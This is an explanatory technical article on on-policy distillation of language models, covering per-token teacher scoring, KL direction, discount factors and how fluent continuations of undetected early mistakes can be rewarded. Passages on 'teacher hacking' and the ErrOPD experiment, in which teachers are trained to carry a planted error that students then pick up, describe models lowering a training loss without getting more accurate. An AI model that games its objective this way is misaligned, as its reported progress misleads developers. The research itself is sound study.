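# How token-by-token teacher feedback can reward fluent continuations of undetected early mistakes

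## How a teacher scores every token of a student's answer

On-policy distillation (OPD) trains one language model, the student, with the help of another, the teacher. The student writes an answer to a question, and every token, or small piece of text, in that answer then gets a score based on the probability the teacher assigns to it given all the text before it. This feedback is detailed and takes little compute, but it has a possible weakness. If the student makes an early mistake and the scores don't reflect it, text that follows naturally from the mistake may score well, and training may then teach the student to continue its errors fluently. There is evidence that this happens, but also that it often does not.

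### Three sources of feedback

A language model takes a prefix, which is the question plus all the tokens written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and repeats this until the answer is complete. A complete answer is called a rollout. Because the draws are random, two rollouts for the same question usually differ.

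The simplest way to improve such a model is to train it to imitate a teacher. The teacher writes answers, and training raises the student's probability for each token the teacher chose. The student learns from every token, but all the prefixes it trains on come from the teacher. In use, it has to continue from prefixes it wrote itself, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias.

Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own answers. An outcome check, such as comparison with a known result or a run of unit tests, grades each finished answer. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which appears in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The student writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If right answers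 earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

GRPO applies that one number to every token of the answer. If a wrong answer has nine sound steps and one bad one, the update lowers the probability of all ten alike. If all eight answers fail, their rewards do not differ and the model learns nothing from the question. For this reason, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) discards any question on which all sixteen sampled answers are wrong.

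On-policy distillation (OPD) uses prefixes the student wrote, as reinforcement learning does, but gives feedback on every token, as imitation learning does. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea to DAgger, a 2011 algorithm in which an expert gives guidance in situations the learner itself has reached. MiniLLM and GKD later applied it to language models.

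### One training step

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on the two models, describes the procedure simply. Here $\pi_S$ denotes the student's probabilities, $\pi_T$ the teacher's, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $c_t$ the prefix before it.

1. The student samples an answer, and the software stores the log-probability the student gave to each token it drew.
2. The teacher processes the question and the finished answer in a single forward pass, which yields the teacher's log-probability for each of those same tokens. One pass is enough because the text already exists, so the network can handle all positions at once. The teacher writes nothing.
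3. Subtraction gives each token its score: $s_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid c_t)$.
4. The student's parameters $\theta$ move in the direction $\sum_t s_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_S(y_t \mid c_t)$. This raises the probability of tokens with a positive score and lowers it for tokens with a negative one, more strongly the larger the score.

The student then writes new answers and the cycle repeats. If the student and teacher give a token the same probability, its score is zero and it contributes nothing to the update, whether it was right or wrong.

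None of these four steps checks whether the final answer is correct. They also don't require a group of answers per question, because they compare the student with the teacher instead of comparing the student's attempts with each other. *GLM-5* (2026) names this as a practical advantage over its reinforcement learning stages. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post that many later reports cite, notes that training can also use partial rollouts, which are unfinished answers. The same post sets the discount factor to zero, so a token's update gives no weight to the scores of later tokens.

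### Reverse and forward KL

The usual measure of the gap between two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It comes in two directions. At a prefix $c$, with $v$ running over the vocabulary,

$$\text{reverse KL} = \sum_v \pi_S(v \mid c)\,\log\frac{\pi_S(v \mid c)}{\pi_T(v \mid c)}, \qquad \text{forward KL} = \sum_v \pi_T(v \mid c)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(v \mid c)}{\pi_S(v \mid c)}.$$

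Reverse KL averages over the tokens the student would write, forward KL over the tokens the teacher would write. Take the prefix "7 × 8 =" and pretend that the vocabulary holds only three tokens:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Score if sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.10 |
| 54 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| 48 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

The reverse KL here is 1.23 and the forward KL is 0.83. If the student samples many times from this prefix, its average score is 0.30 × 1.10 − 0.60 × 2.48 − 0.10 × 0.69 = −1.23, the negative of the reverse KL. So the training step above reduces reverse KL, using one random sample at a time.

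The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the student cannot copy the teacher exactly. For example, a teacher might assign probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 to three continuations. One student concentrates on the first, with 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, while another spreads its probability more evenly, with 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Reverse KL is lower for the first student (0.48 against 0.58) because it penalizes placing probability where the teacher has little. Forward KL penalizes giving low probability to continuations the teacher considers likely, so it is lower for the second student (0.28 against 0.80). Researchers call reverse KL "mode-seeking" because it can favor a student that concentrates on one of the teacher's likely continuations.

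### Scoring one token or the whole distribution

The training step uses only the token the student sampled at each position. The teacher's forward pass already computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so a developer can instead use them all to calculate the exact KL sum. An intermediate option is to compare only the top $K$ candidates.

Scoring only the sampled token loses some information. When the student samples "54" and gets a score of −2.48, the update makes "54" less likely, but the score doesn't indicate that "56" is a better choice. Song and Zheng explain that the other tokens gain probability in proportion to what the student already gives them. In the example, "56" gains three times as much as "48" only because the student already gave it three times the probability. A correct token that the student gives almost no probability would gain almost nothing.

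*DeepSeek-V4* reports that the one-token method's gradient estimates are noisy and often make training unstable, so it compares probabilities across the full vocabulary instead. The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so storing all those probabilities would take a lot of space. DeepSeek's engineers save only the output of the teacher's last internal layer and recompute the probabilities when training needs them. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) tests both approaches on a small text-recognition model and reports better overall results from top-$K$ comparison.

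The size of the advantage is less clear than such choices suggest. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter student on mathematics and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks. The average rose from 28.2 to 36.4 with sampled-token scoring and to 41.7 with comparison over the teacher's top candidates. But student and teacher sometimes split the same text into different tokens, which produced false penalties. When the researchers excluded the special tokens that caused this, sampled-token scoring reached 40.7, so most of the gap in this experiment came from the mismatch.

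Full comparison also leaves the prefix unchanged. It gives more information about what the teacher would write next, but doesn't directly measure whether the text so far was worth continuing.

Some developers soften the scores. In its second distillation stage, Nemotron 3.5 Super replaced the teacher's probabilities with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student, so that no score could fall below about −0.22. In the example, the mixture shrinks the penalty on "54" from −2.48 to −0.20 and the reward on "56" from +1.10 to +0.34. NVIDIA did this for stability, but it also means that the mixture penalizes a blatant error little more than a mild one.

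### A teacher without a second model

In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the teacher is the same model as the student, but with extra material in its prompt, such as a worked solution, a demonstration or feedback from running the student's code. The student answers the question without this material, which is called privileged information, and the teacher scores the answer token by token. The rest of the step is unchanged. OPSD is attractive when no stronger model exists or running one costs too much, but the extra information changes what the scores mean.

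### Why developers use it

The best-known argument for OPD is that it needs less compute than reinforcement learning. The Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on teacher-written answers and trained it further with each method, using only mathematics and coding questions. On AIME'24, a set of thirty competition problems, the model initially scored 55.0%. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, and OPD raised it to 74.4% using 1,800. OPD also raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning did not change it.

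The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Qwen's teachers were models of 32 or 235 billion parameters that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the tenfold saving is available only to someone who already has such a model. Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the result and raised a similar student's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. It reports a saving of 9 to 30 times, but this is relative to further training on teacher-written text, and it extrapolated the compute for that alternative without running it.

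By 2026 a second use, merging specialist models into one, had become at least as prominent. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) proposed it in January as multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers first train separate experts in fields such as mathematics, coding and conversation, mostly by reinforcement learning. A single student then answers questions from all these fields, and the expert in each field scores the student's answers there. In DeepSeek-V4 this method replaced an entire stage of mixed reinforcement learning. NVIDIA rebuilt its post-training around it for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) used it to combine a reasoning expert with an agentic one, which is trained to carry out tasks with tools. Research notes on Hugging Face titled *Kimi K3* describe the same approach with nine experts for Moonshot AI's model of that name. GLM-5's developers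 instead used the method to recover earlier skills that successive training stages had eroded, with the final checkpoints of those stages as teachers.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, *Motif 3*, the *Beam Model Technical Report* and *Micius-Flash*, all from the second half of 2026, also describe merging of this kind. They share the same outline but differ on what to compare.

| Report | Teachers | What the loss compares |
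|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5* | checkpoints from its own earlier stages | sampled token |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | more than ten specialists | full vocabulary, reverse KL |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | twelve specialists | full vocabulary |
| *Motif 3* | seven specialists | sampled token |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | four specialists at a time (Super only) | sampled token |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | two experts | full vocabulary, reverse KL |
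| *Micius-Flash* | four specialists | teacher's top 32 tokens plus one category for the rest, forward KL |

Several of these pipelines run the distillation stage without checking whether the final answer is correct. Motif 3's developers turned off automatic answer grading so that it could not influence training, and Solar Open 2 used the KL divergence as its entire objective. The specialist teachers had usually been trained with such checks earlier, during their own reinforcement learning. During distillation, however, a student's wrong final answer is penalized only if the teacher's probabilities happen to disfavor it.

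## A plausible next token is not a correct step

A good teacher rarely follows sound reasoning with a bad step, so the tokens it assigns high probability are usually sound. But once the student has made a mistake, unsound tokens can also score well if they follow naturally from the false statement.

If the tokens that make up an early mistake score near zero or above, the distillation loss does not directly discourage the mistake. Training may then make the student better at completing wrong answers without making it more likely to reach right ones. This can happen even if the teacher would have solved the problem on its own.

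### The ice cubes in the frying pan

Thinking Machines Lab's post gives an example using a student model's real answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The question comes from SimpleBench, a benchmark of everyday reasoning questions with a catch. The correct answer is zero, because ice melts in a hot pan. The student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, solves it correctly.

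The teacher gave heavy penalties to the tokens that began the phrases leading the student astray. The post likens these to "forking tokens", the points where reasoning can go in different directions. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it was "entirely predictable" from the text before it.

This is how the method should work. Once the student has started the arithmetic, penalizing the final number would mostly discourage it from finishing a calculation consistently. The correction should come at the fork, and the scores were most negative there. But this depends heavily on the score at the fork. If the teacher had given the arithmetic opening about the same probability as the student did, the fork would have scored near zero, and the final answer would still have received little penalty. The student could then have trained on a wrong answer in which no token carried a serious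 penalty.

### Prefix value and undetected mistakes

The prefix value is the probability that a stated model, continuing from a prefix, reaches a correct answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a reasoning step in this way. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, focus on how much a step changes it. For a model $M$, a prefix $c$ and a next step $a$:

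$$V_M(c) = \Pr(\text{correct answer} \mid M \text{ continues from } c), \qquad \Delta_M(a) = V_M(c, a) - V_M(c).$$

A mistake is a step that lowers prefix value sharply. An undetected mistake is a mistake whose tokens all score near zero or above.

For example, a problem says a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount and asks for the original price. The answer is $50, but the student takes 20% of $40 instead of 20% of the original price. The figures below are invented, and each phrase counts as one token. Before the first phrase, the student's chance of a correct answer is 0.70.

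| Student writes | Prefix value afterwards | Score if the teacher flags the mistake | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% of 40" | 0.10 | −2.30 | −0.04 |
| "is 8" | 0.10 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| "so it cost 48" | 0.00 | +0.12 | +0.12 |

The second phrase is true, and the third follows from the first two. The second and third phrases each have the same score in both columns because the mistake is already in the prefix. In the last column the scores add up to +0.12, so the teacher assigns this wrong answer a slightly higher probability than the student does.

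Researchers usually estimate prefix value by sampling several continuations and taking the fraction that succeed. With sixteen continuations and a true value of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of 0.125, so small drops are hard to distinguish from sampling noise, and any cutoff for a "sharp" drop has to allow for that.

A prefix's value also depends heavily on which model continues it. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) took ten problems that a 4-billion-parameter teacher solved in all four attempts and a 1.7-billion-parameter student failed in all four. They cut the student's failed answers at nearly 6,000 points where the two models preferred different tokens. The student succeeded about 10% of the time when it continued from these points, and success rose by about 80 percentage points when the teacher continued. The researchers chose the problems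 to make this gap visible, so it will be smaller elsewhere, but it shows that one model can easily recover from text that another rarely recovers from.

Using the strongest available model doesn't solve this. Setlur and colleagues point out that a model able to succeed from any prefix gives good and bad steps the same value, so $\Delta$ is close to zero everywhere. A very weak model doesn't help either, because it fails from every prefix. The student's own prefix value is the natural default here, because the student will have to finish its own answers when it is used. The teacher's value instead measures whether the teacher could still have reached a correct answer.

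### What "unhackable" promises

Thinking Machines Lab's post also calls reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that low KL always goes with behavior the teacher itself makes probable. There is a solid basis for this. Added up along answers that the student samples, the token-by-token divergences equal the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_T(y \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}_t\Big].$$

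Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is a complete answer, and $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the reverse KL at token $t$. If the total reaches zero, the student produces each answer as often as the teacher does, so it would solve the ice-cube question at the same rate.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the KL divergence rises above zero. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the two models' accuracies can differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A total KL of 0.02 limits the difference to 10 percentage points, but in a 1,000-token answer that means an average of 0.00002 per token. Even an average of 0.001 per token adds up to 1, which allows a difference of 71 points. The guarantee is also only relative to the teacher, whose own answers may be wrong.

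The experimental evidence is mixed. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines teacher hacking as training in which the student moves closer to the teacher but further from the distribution the teacher was meant to approximate. The researchers used a third model in place of that true distribution so they could measure both distances. Teacher hacking appeared when the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of teacher-written answers, but not when either model generated fresh answers during training. This supports the post's claim, though the tasks were summarization, translation and instruction following, and the experiments measured distance between distributions, not the correctness of long chains of reasoning.

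*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that during OPD on mathematics, the share of the student's answers that fell into repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. After enough repetitions, the teacher also predicts another one, so the divergence between them almost vanishes. In one answer that kept repeating "You are a helpful assistant", the median divergence was 0.0004 per token. The total over the whole answer still includes any disagreement from when the loop began, but a per-token average dilutes it. If 500 tokens carry a total divergence of 5, the average is 0.01, and another 4,500 tokens of near-perfect agreement bring it down to about 0.001. So low KL divergence on text the student wrote doesn't show that the teacher would have written that text.

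### The argument in four premises

A loop is easy to spot. The more worrying case is an answer that reads well and is wrong. The argument that OPD can encourage such answers has four premises:

1. The teacher does not flag the mistake when the student makes it.
2. Given the flawed prefix, the teacher rates a coherent continuation as likely.
3. The loss adds up comparisons made at single tokens.
4. The loss can therefore fall while correctness does not improve.

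There is good evidence that teachers do not generally miss mistakes. In a separate experiment, Li, Hou and colleagues replaced some of the student's tokens with the teacher's preferred ones as the student wrote. The student solved 28.4% of the problems alone and 36.1% with about 23 replacements per answer at randomly chosen points of disagreement. Choosing a similar number of points by high KL instead raised the score by another 18 percentage points. This strongly suggests that the teacher's probabilities carry some information about where answers go wrong.

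But this information holds only on average. In the experiment on failed answers, replacing a single token raised the student's success only from 9.9% to 11.3%. A classifier using all the features the researchers tested, including the teacher's probability for the student's token, scored 0.55 at predicting which replacements would help, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. So a teacher can be useful overall and still miss the mistake that makes a particular answer wrong. A direct test would sample continuations before and after every step, find the steps where prefix value drops sharply, and calculate what share of those steps the teacher scored near zero.

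The teacher may not simply go along with a flawed prefix. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that after a reasoning error, the teacher's probability splits between continuing and turning back with a word such as "Wait" or "Actually". If the split is even and the student gives continuing a 99% probability, the continuation scores log(0.50/0.99) = −0.68, which is a penalty. Jiang and colleagues still see a problem, because reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, and the student almost never writes the correcting word it needs to learn.

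The teacher often succeeds when it takes over from failed answers, but it may still give only a small penalty to each token that continues a mistake, because it need not turn back at once. If it has a 2% chance of turning back at each token, it will do so within 100 tokens 87% of the time, yet a student that always carries on receives a score of only −0.02 per token. The penalty is spread over a hundred tokens, most of which are not themselves mistakes. To measure this, researchers could insert known mistakes into sound solutions and track the teacher's probability of correcting them at each later token. The distance from the mistake matters, as *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that teachers reach the correct answer much less often when they take over later in a wrong one.

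The equation above shows that adding up the single-token comparisons gives a comparison of whole answers, so the sum itself is sound. Any problem must lie in the update, which usually ignores the scores of later tokens. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges in its post that counting later scores would be "more mathematically correct" but reports no improvement from it. Counting them would probably also help little when the later tokens fluently continue an undetected mistake. If those tokens all score near zero, they barely change the mistake's score, and if their scores are positive, they make the mistake look better. Matched training runs with and without later scores could test this if they measured how often the student makes the mistake from the same correct prefix.

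A student's loss can fall while its accuracy also falls. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a student only on problems it often failed. Its KL divergence from the teacher kept falling while its accuracy on a thirty-problem test declined. But falling loss usually accompanies rising accuracy, as in the Qwen results, and the same training code improved a different student by 4.6 points on easier problems.

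A decline could also have causes other than flawed prefixes. Li, Hou and colleagues saw agreement with the teacher rise steadily in several model pairs while accuracy stalled or fell, and they suspect that training made the student less certain at tokens where it already preferred the right choice. The cleanest test would be to train two copies of a student on the same answers, but exclude every token after the first mistake from one copy's training. If this prevented the decline, and excluding an equal number of other tokens did not, flawed prefixes would be the likely cause.

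### Three effects with different consequences

"Learning to continue errors" can refer to three changes in the student: it may write more coherent text after a mistake, make the mistake more often, or correct itself less often. Let $m$ be the share of answers containing a certain mistake, $r$ the share of those that the student repairs, and $a$ its accuracy when it avoids the mistake. Its overall accuracy is $(1-m)a + mr$. With $a$ = 0.90:

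| Change during training | $m$ | $r$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.25 | 64.0% |
| More coherent text after the mistake | 0.40 | 0.25 | 64.0% |
| More frequent mistake | 0.50 | 0.25 | 57.5% |
| Less frequent self-correction | 0.40 | 0.10 | 58.0% |

The most direct consequence of the argument is that the student's text after a mistake becomes more coherent. Suppose that after the mistake the student continues coherently 60% of the time and incoherently 40% of the time, while the teacher's figures are 90% and 10%. A coherent continuation scores +0.41 and an incoherent one −1.39, so the student learns to continue coherently. Its accuracy needn't change, since both kinds of continuation end in a wrong answer. The harm, if any, is that the wrong answer becomes more convincing to a reader.

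The mistake itself becomes more frequent only if something raises its probability at the sound prefix before it. A teacher that makes the mistake more often than the student can do this directly. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) trained teachers to end a list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs. Among students that almost never made this error, 42 training steps with reverse KL raised its rate by less than 0.05 percentage points, while forward KL raised it by 13 to 23 points. But when students from one family already made the error in as few as 0.11% of their outputs, reverse KL brought them to at least half the teacher's rate in the same number of steps. With longer training, some of the initially clean students also acquired the error. These results suggest that reverse KL is better at amplifying an existing error than at introducing a new one, though the error was a simple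 formatting fault planted in the teacher, so the rates may not carry over to reasoning.

The same comparison between teacher and student determines whether OPD encourages self-correction. If the teacher is less likely than the student to start a correction after a flawed prefix, the student's "Wait" gets a negative score and becomes rarer. If the teacher is more likely to do so, OPD should encourage self-correction, even if slowly. Final accuracy alone can't distinguish more frequent mistakes from less frequent repair, as the nearly equal figures in the table show. An experiment has to measure the mistake rate from sound prefixes and the repair rate from flawed ones.

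### Hard cases for the definitions

A student may solve a problem by a valid route that the teacher would rarely take. Its tokens then score negatively although the prefix value holds up, which makes them a false alarm and not a mistake. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, treat this as one of two basic failures of OPD, alongside a teacher that gives high probability to a wrong answer. Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, sorts tokens by both properties at once:

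| | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student nearly agree | safe imitation | agreement-on-failure |
| They differ clearly | productive divergence | harmful divergence |

Ma calls these labels descriptive. Agreement-on-failure includes every sound step before the mistake as well as the fluent text after it, so its size is not a count of undetected mistakes. If the unusual route is valid but too laborious for the student to finish, prefix value drops and a logically correct step counts as a mistake under the definition. That is tolerable when the goal is right answers, but prefix value can't replace a check of the logic.

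The reverse happens with a slip that the student later fixes. Suppose it writes "7 × 8 = 54" and then corrects the number to 56. Jiang and colleagues would count the text up to the slip as a failed prefix, because no correct solution can follow without retracting something. But if the student reliably corrects the slip, the prefix value hardly changes, so the slip is not a mistake in the sense used here, though it would be for a student that never rereads its work.

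The hardest case is a wrong assumption that the teacher shares. If both models treat the ice-cube question as arithmetic, the fork scores near zero, and neither model's prefix value falls much, because neither was likely to succeed anyway. Any habitual error causes a milder version of this problem. Suppose the student takes a wrong turn 90% of the time, and has a 5% chance of success after the wrong turn and an 80% chance after the right one. Its prefix value before the turn is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.125, so the wrong turn lowers it by only 0.075, which sixteen continuations would not reliably detect. The more often the student makes an error, the less its prefix value falls when it does. Checking the final answer would show that something went wrong, but locating the error takes a different model that sometimes gets the step right, or a person who can judge the step directly.

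## Why the update for an early token ignores what follows it

The standard OPD update adjusts each token's probability using only that token's score. Suppose a student makes a mistake and then disagrees with the teacher for the next 500 tokens. The update lowers the probability of many of those tokens, but it doesn't use that disagreement to penalize the mistake that led to them.

An update that followed the exact gradient of the KL divergence between whole answers would account for what follows an early token. Developers usually avoid this update because it is noisy. For undetected mistakes, the bigger problem is that it discourages tokens that lead to disagreement with the teacher, which are not always the tokens that lead to wrong answers.

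### From whole answers to single tokens

Fu and colleagues derive both versions of the update. As before, $s_t$ is the score of the token at position $t$. Let $g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_S(y_t \mid c_t)$ be the change in the student's parameters that makes this token more likely.

1. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The total score $\sum_t s_t$ is therefore the teacher's log-probability for the whole answer minus the student's, and its average over the student's answers is the negative of the KL divergence.
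2. To reduce the divergence, training has to raise that average. Differentiating it gives

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t'} s_{t'}\Big)\Big(\sum_t g_t\Big)\Big].$$

   The scores themselves also depend on the parameters, but that contribution averages to zero. At this stage every token gets credit for the entire answer, including the text before it.
3. The scores of earlier tokens cancel out. Once the prefix is fixed, those scores are fixed too, and $g_t$ averages to zero over the student's possible next tokens because their probabilities always sum to 1. This leaves the sequence-level estimator:

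$$\hat g_{\text{seq}} = \sum_t \Big(\sum_{t' \ge t} s_{t'}\Big)\, g_t.$$

4. Dropping the scores of later tokens as well gives the token-level estimator, which is the update most developers use:

$$\hat g_{\text{tok}} = \sum_t s_t\, g_t.$$

In the shirt problem, the three phrases scored −0.04, +0.04 and +0.12 when the teacher missed the mistake. The token-level update multiplies the mistaken first phrase by its own score, −0.04, which discourages it very slightly, while the sequence-level update multiplies it by the sum of all three scores, +0.12, which encourages it.

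*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the token-level update correctly estimates how to reduce the divergence at a fixed prefix, and is biased only as an estimate for whole answers. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, describe the update as a partial derivative because it leaves out how a token affects the tokens after it. An early mistake does most of its damage through this effect on later tokens.

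### The discount factor

A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 connects the two estimators:

$$\hat g_\gamma = \sum_t \Big(\sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t} s_{t'}\Big)\, g_t.$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives the token-level update, and setting it to 1 gives the sequence-level one. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the mistaken phrase in the shirt problem gets −0.04 + 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.12 = +0.01. In long answers, later scores can lose most of their weight even when $\gamma$ is near 1. At 0.99, a score 100 tokens later counts for 37% of its full value, and one 500 tokens later for less than 1%.

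The main argument for a low value is that it reduces noise. Fu and colleagues assume that scores and gradients are bounded, then bound how fast the variance of each update can grow with the number of tokens, $T$. The token-level update adds up $T$ bounded terms, so its size grows at most like $T$ and its variance at most like $T^2$. The sequence-level update multiplies a sum of $T$ scores by a sum of $T$ gradients, so its size can grow like $T^2$ and its variance like $T^4$. Making answers ten times longer therefore raises the token-level variance bound 100-fold and the sequence-level variance bound 10,000-fold.

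These are worst cases, and real training may be much less noisy. If the scores were independent and averaged zero, the variances would instead grow roughly like $T$ and $T^2$, so the sequence-level update would still become relatively noisier as answers got longer.

Tang and Munos reduce the noise without changing the average update by subtracting a baseline from each answer's total. The baseline is the average total for the student's other answers to the same question, so unlike ordinary OPD, this method requires several answers per question. They note that a useful baseline for individual tokens is hard to compute. Lowering $\gamma$ is easier, but it changes the objective as well as the noise.

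In another toy experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a network with about 4,000 parameters to move a point along a line. In one task the point started at +2 and had to reach −3, and in the other it started at −2 and had to reach +3. They trained a teacher for each task and distilled both into one student, using five values of $\gamma$ and three random seeds. The student consistently learned to move toward both targets with $\gamma = 0$, but with $\gamma = 1$ it often drifted away and settled in the wrong region. In several runs, the gradient variance was at least ten times higher with $\gamma$ at 0.75 or 1 than at smaller values.

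Training became less stable as $\gamma$ rose in the experiment, but noise may not have been the only cause. A student that cannot yet match its teachers can also lower its sequence-level divergence by generating text on which it happens to agree with them.

### Why developers usually choose zero

Thinking Machines Lab gives no figures for its finding that later scores did not help. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999, and none beat the token-level update on AIME'24. Performance fell severely at 0.995 and 0.999. The researchers suspect that noise from hundreds of later tokens obscured the information about the current one.

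In *β-OPSD*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a benefit when they used self-distillation to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model toward an even blend of the student's and the teacher's predictions. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on three sets of competition problems.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.00 | 37.22 | 14.44 |
| Token-level update | 49.44 | 32.78 | 13.06 |
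| Later scores included | 50.56 | 38.33 | 16.67 |

Including later scores improved results by 1.1 to 5.6 points over the token-level update, but much of that difference arose because the token-level update made the model worse. The gains over the untrained model were only 0.6 to 2.2 points, which is not much on such small benchmarks.

The blended target may explain why Xu and colleagues succeeded when others did not. An even blend roughly halves each score, so less noise builds up over the later tokens. When they included later scores but used the teacher's predictions unblended, the student did no better than the untrained model on any of the three benchmarks. So $\gamma = 0$ is a reasonable default, but there is some evidence that later scores can help when they are small enough to keep the total noise low.

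### Does later credit improve the answers?

The theoretical case for later credit comes from Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*. They consider any loss that adds up a divergence $D_t$ at each position of the student's answers, and split its gradient into two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta D_t\Big]}_{\text{local}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t g_t \sum_{t'>t} D_{t'}\Big]}_{\text{future credit}}.$$

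The local term reduces divergence at the prefixes the student has reached. The future-credit term changes which prefixes the student reaches by making a token less likely if more divergence follows it. Common self-distillation methods keep only the local term.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that ignoring what follows an early token can lead to a worse result. Their example has two steps and three possible tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*. The student earns a reward of 1 if its first token is *b*. The student and teacher both start by choosing the first token uniformly, and after *b* or *c* they also agree on the next token. After *a*, the teacher gives the three tokens probabilities of about 0.25, 0.73 and 0.02, but the student's design forces it to give *b* and *c* equal probability, so it cannot match the teacher there.

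The student and teacher already agree on the first token, so the local term doesn't change the student's probabilities for it, and the expected reward stays at 1/3. The full gradient makes the student choose *a* less often, because some disagreement is inevitable after it. The probability of *a* falls to 1/5, those of *b* and *c* rise to 2/5 each, and the expected reward rises to 2/5.

This proves that local credit can be worse, but the improvement depends entirely on where the reward is. The teacher earns only 1/3, so the student's improvement did not come from the teacher's knowledge. If the reward were on *a* instead, the same full gradient would lower the student's reward from 1/3 to 1/5. The gradient moves the student away from *a* because the student can't match the teacher there, whether or not *a* is a mistake.

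### A fork where the exact update makes things worse

The numbers in the following example are invented. A student reaches a point where it can take a wrong branch or a right one. The wrong branch leads to routine arithmetic that the student and teacher write in much the same way, while the right one leads to a long argument that they write quite differently. Divergence is measured in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms.

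| | Wrong branch | Right branch |
|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Later KL divergence | 2 nats | 6 nats |
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The divergence at the fork is only 0.02 nats. Token-level training removes it by moving the student's probability to the teacher's 50%, where the gradient from that token is zero.

Now suppose that training uses the full sequence objective and that the later divergences stay fixed. The best probability for a branch $b$ is then proportional to the teacher's probability multiplied by a penalty for the divergence $K_b$ that follows:

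$$\pi^*(b) \propto \pi_T(b)\, e^{-K_b}.$$

Since the teacher gives both branches the same probability, the odds in favor of the wrong branch are $e^{6-2} = e^4$, or about 55 to 1, so the student takes it 98% of the time.

| | Wrong branch taken | Total KL | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 3.62 | 35.0% |
| Token-level optimum | 50% | 4.00 | 42.5% |
| Sequence-level optimum | 98% | 2.67 | 6.3% |
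| Sequence-level optimum, later costs swapped | 2% | 2.67 | 78.7% |

Token-level training raises accuracy here, but it also raises the total divergence because it sends the student more often to the branch where the models disagree. The sequence objective lowers the total divergence, but accuracy falls sharply. If the 2 and the 6 are swapped, the same objective almost eliminates the mistake. Future credit therefore passes later disagreement back to earlier tokens whether or not those tokens are mistakes, so it helps only if mistakes lead to more disagreement than correct steps do.

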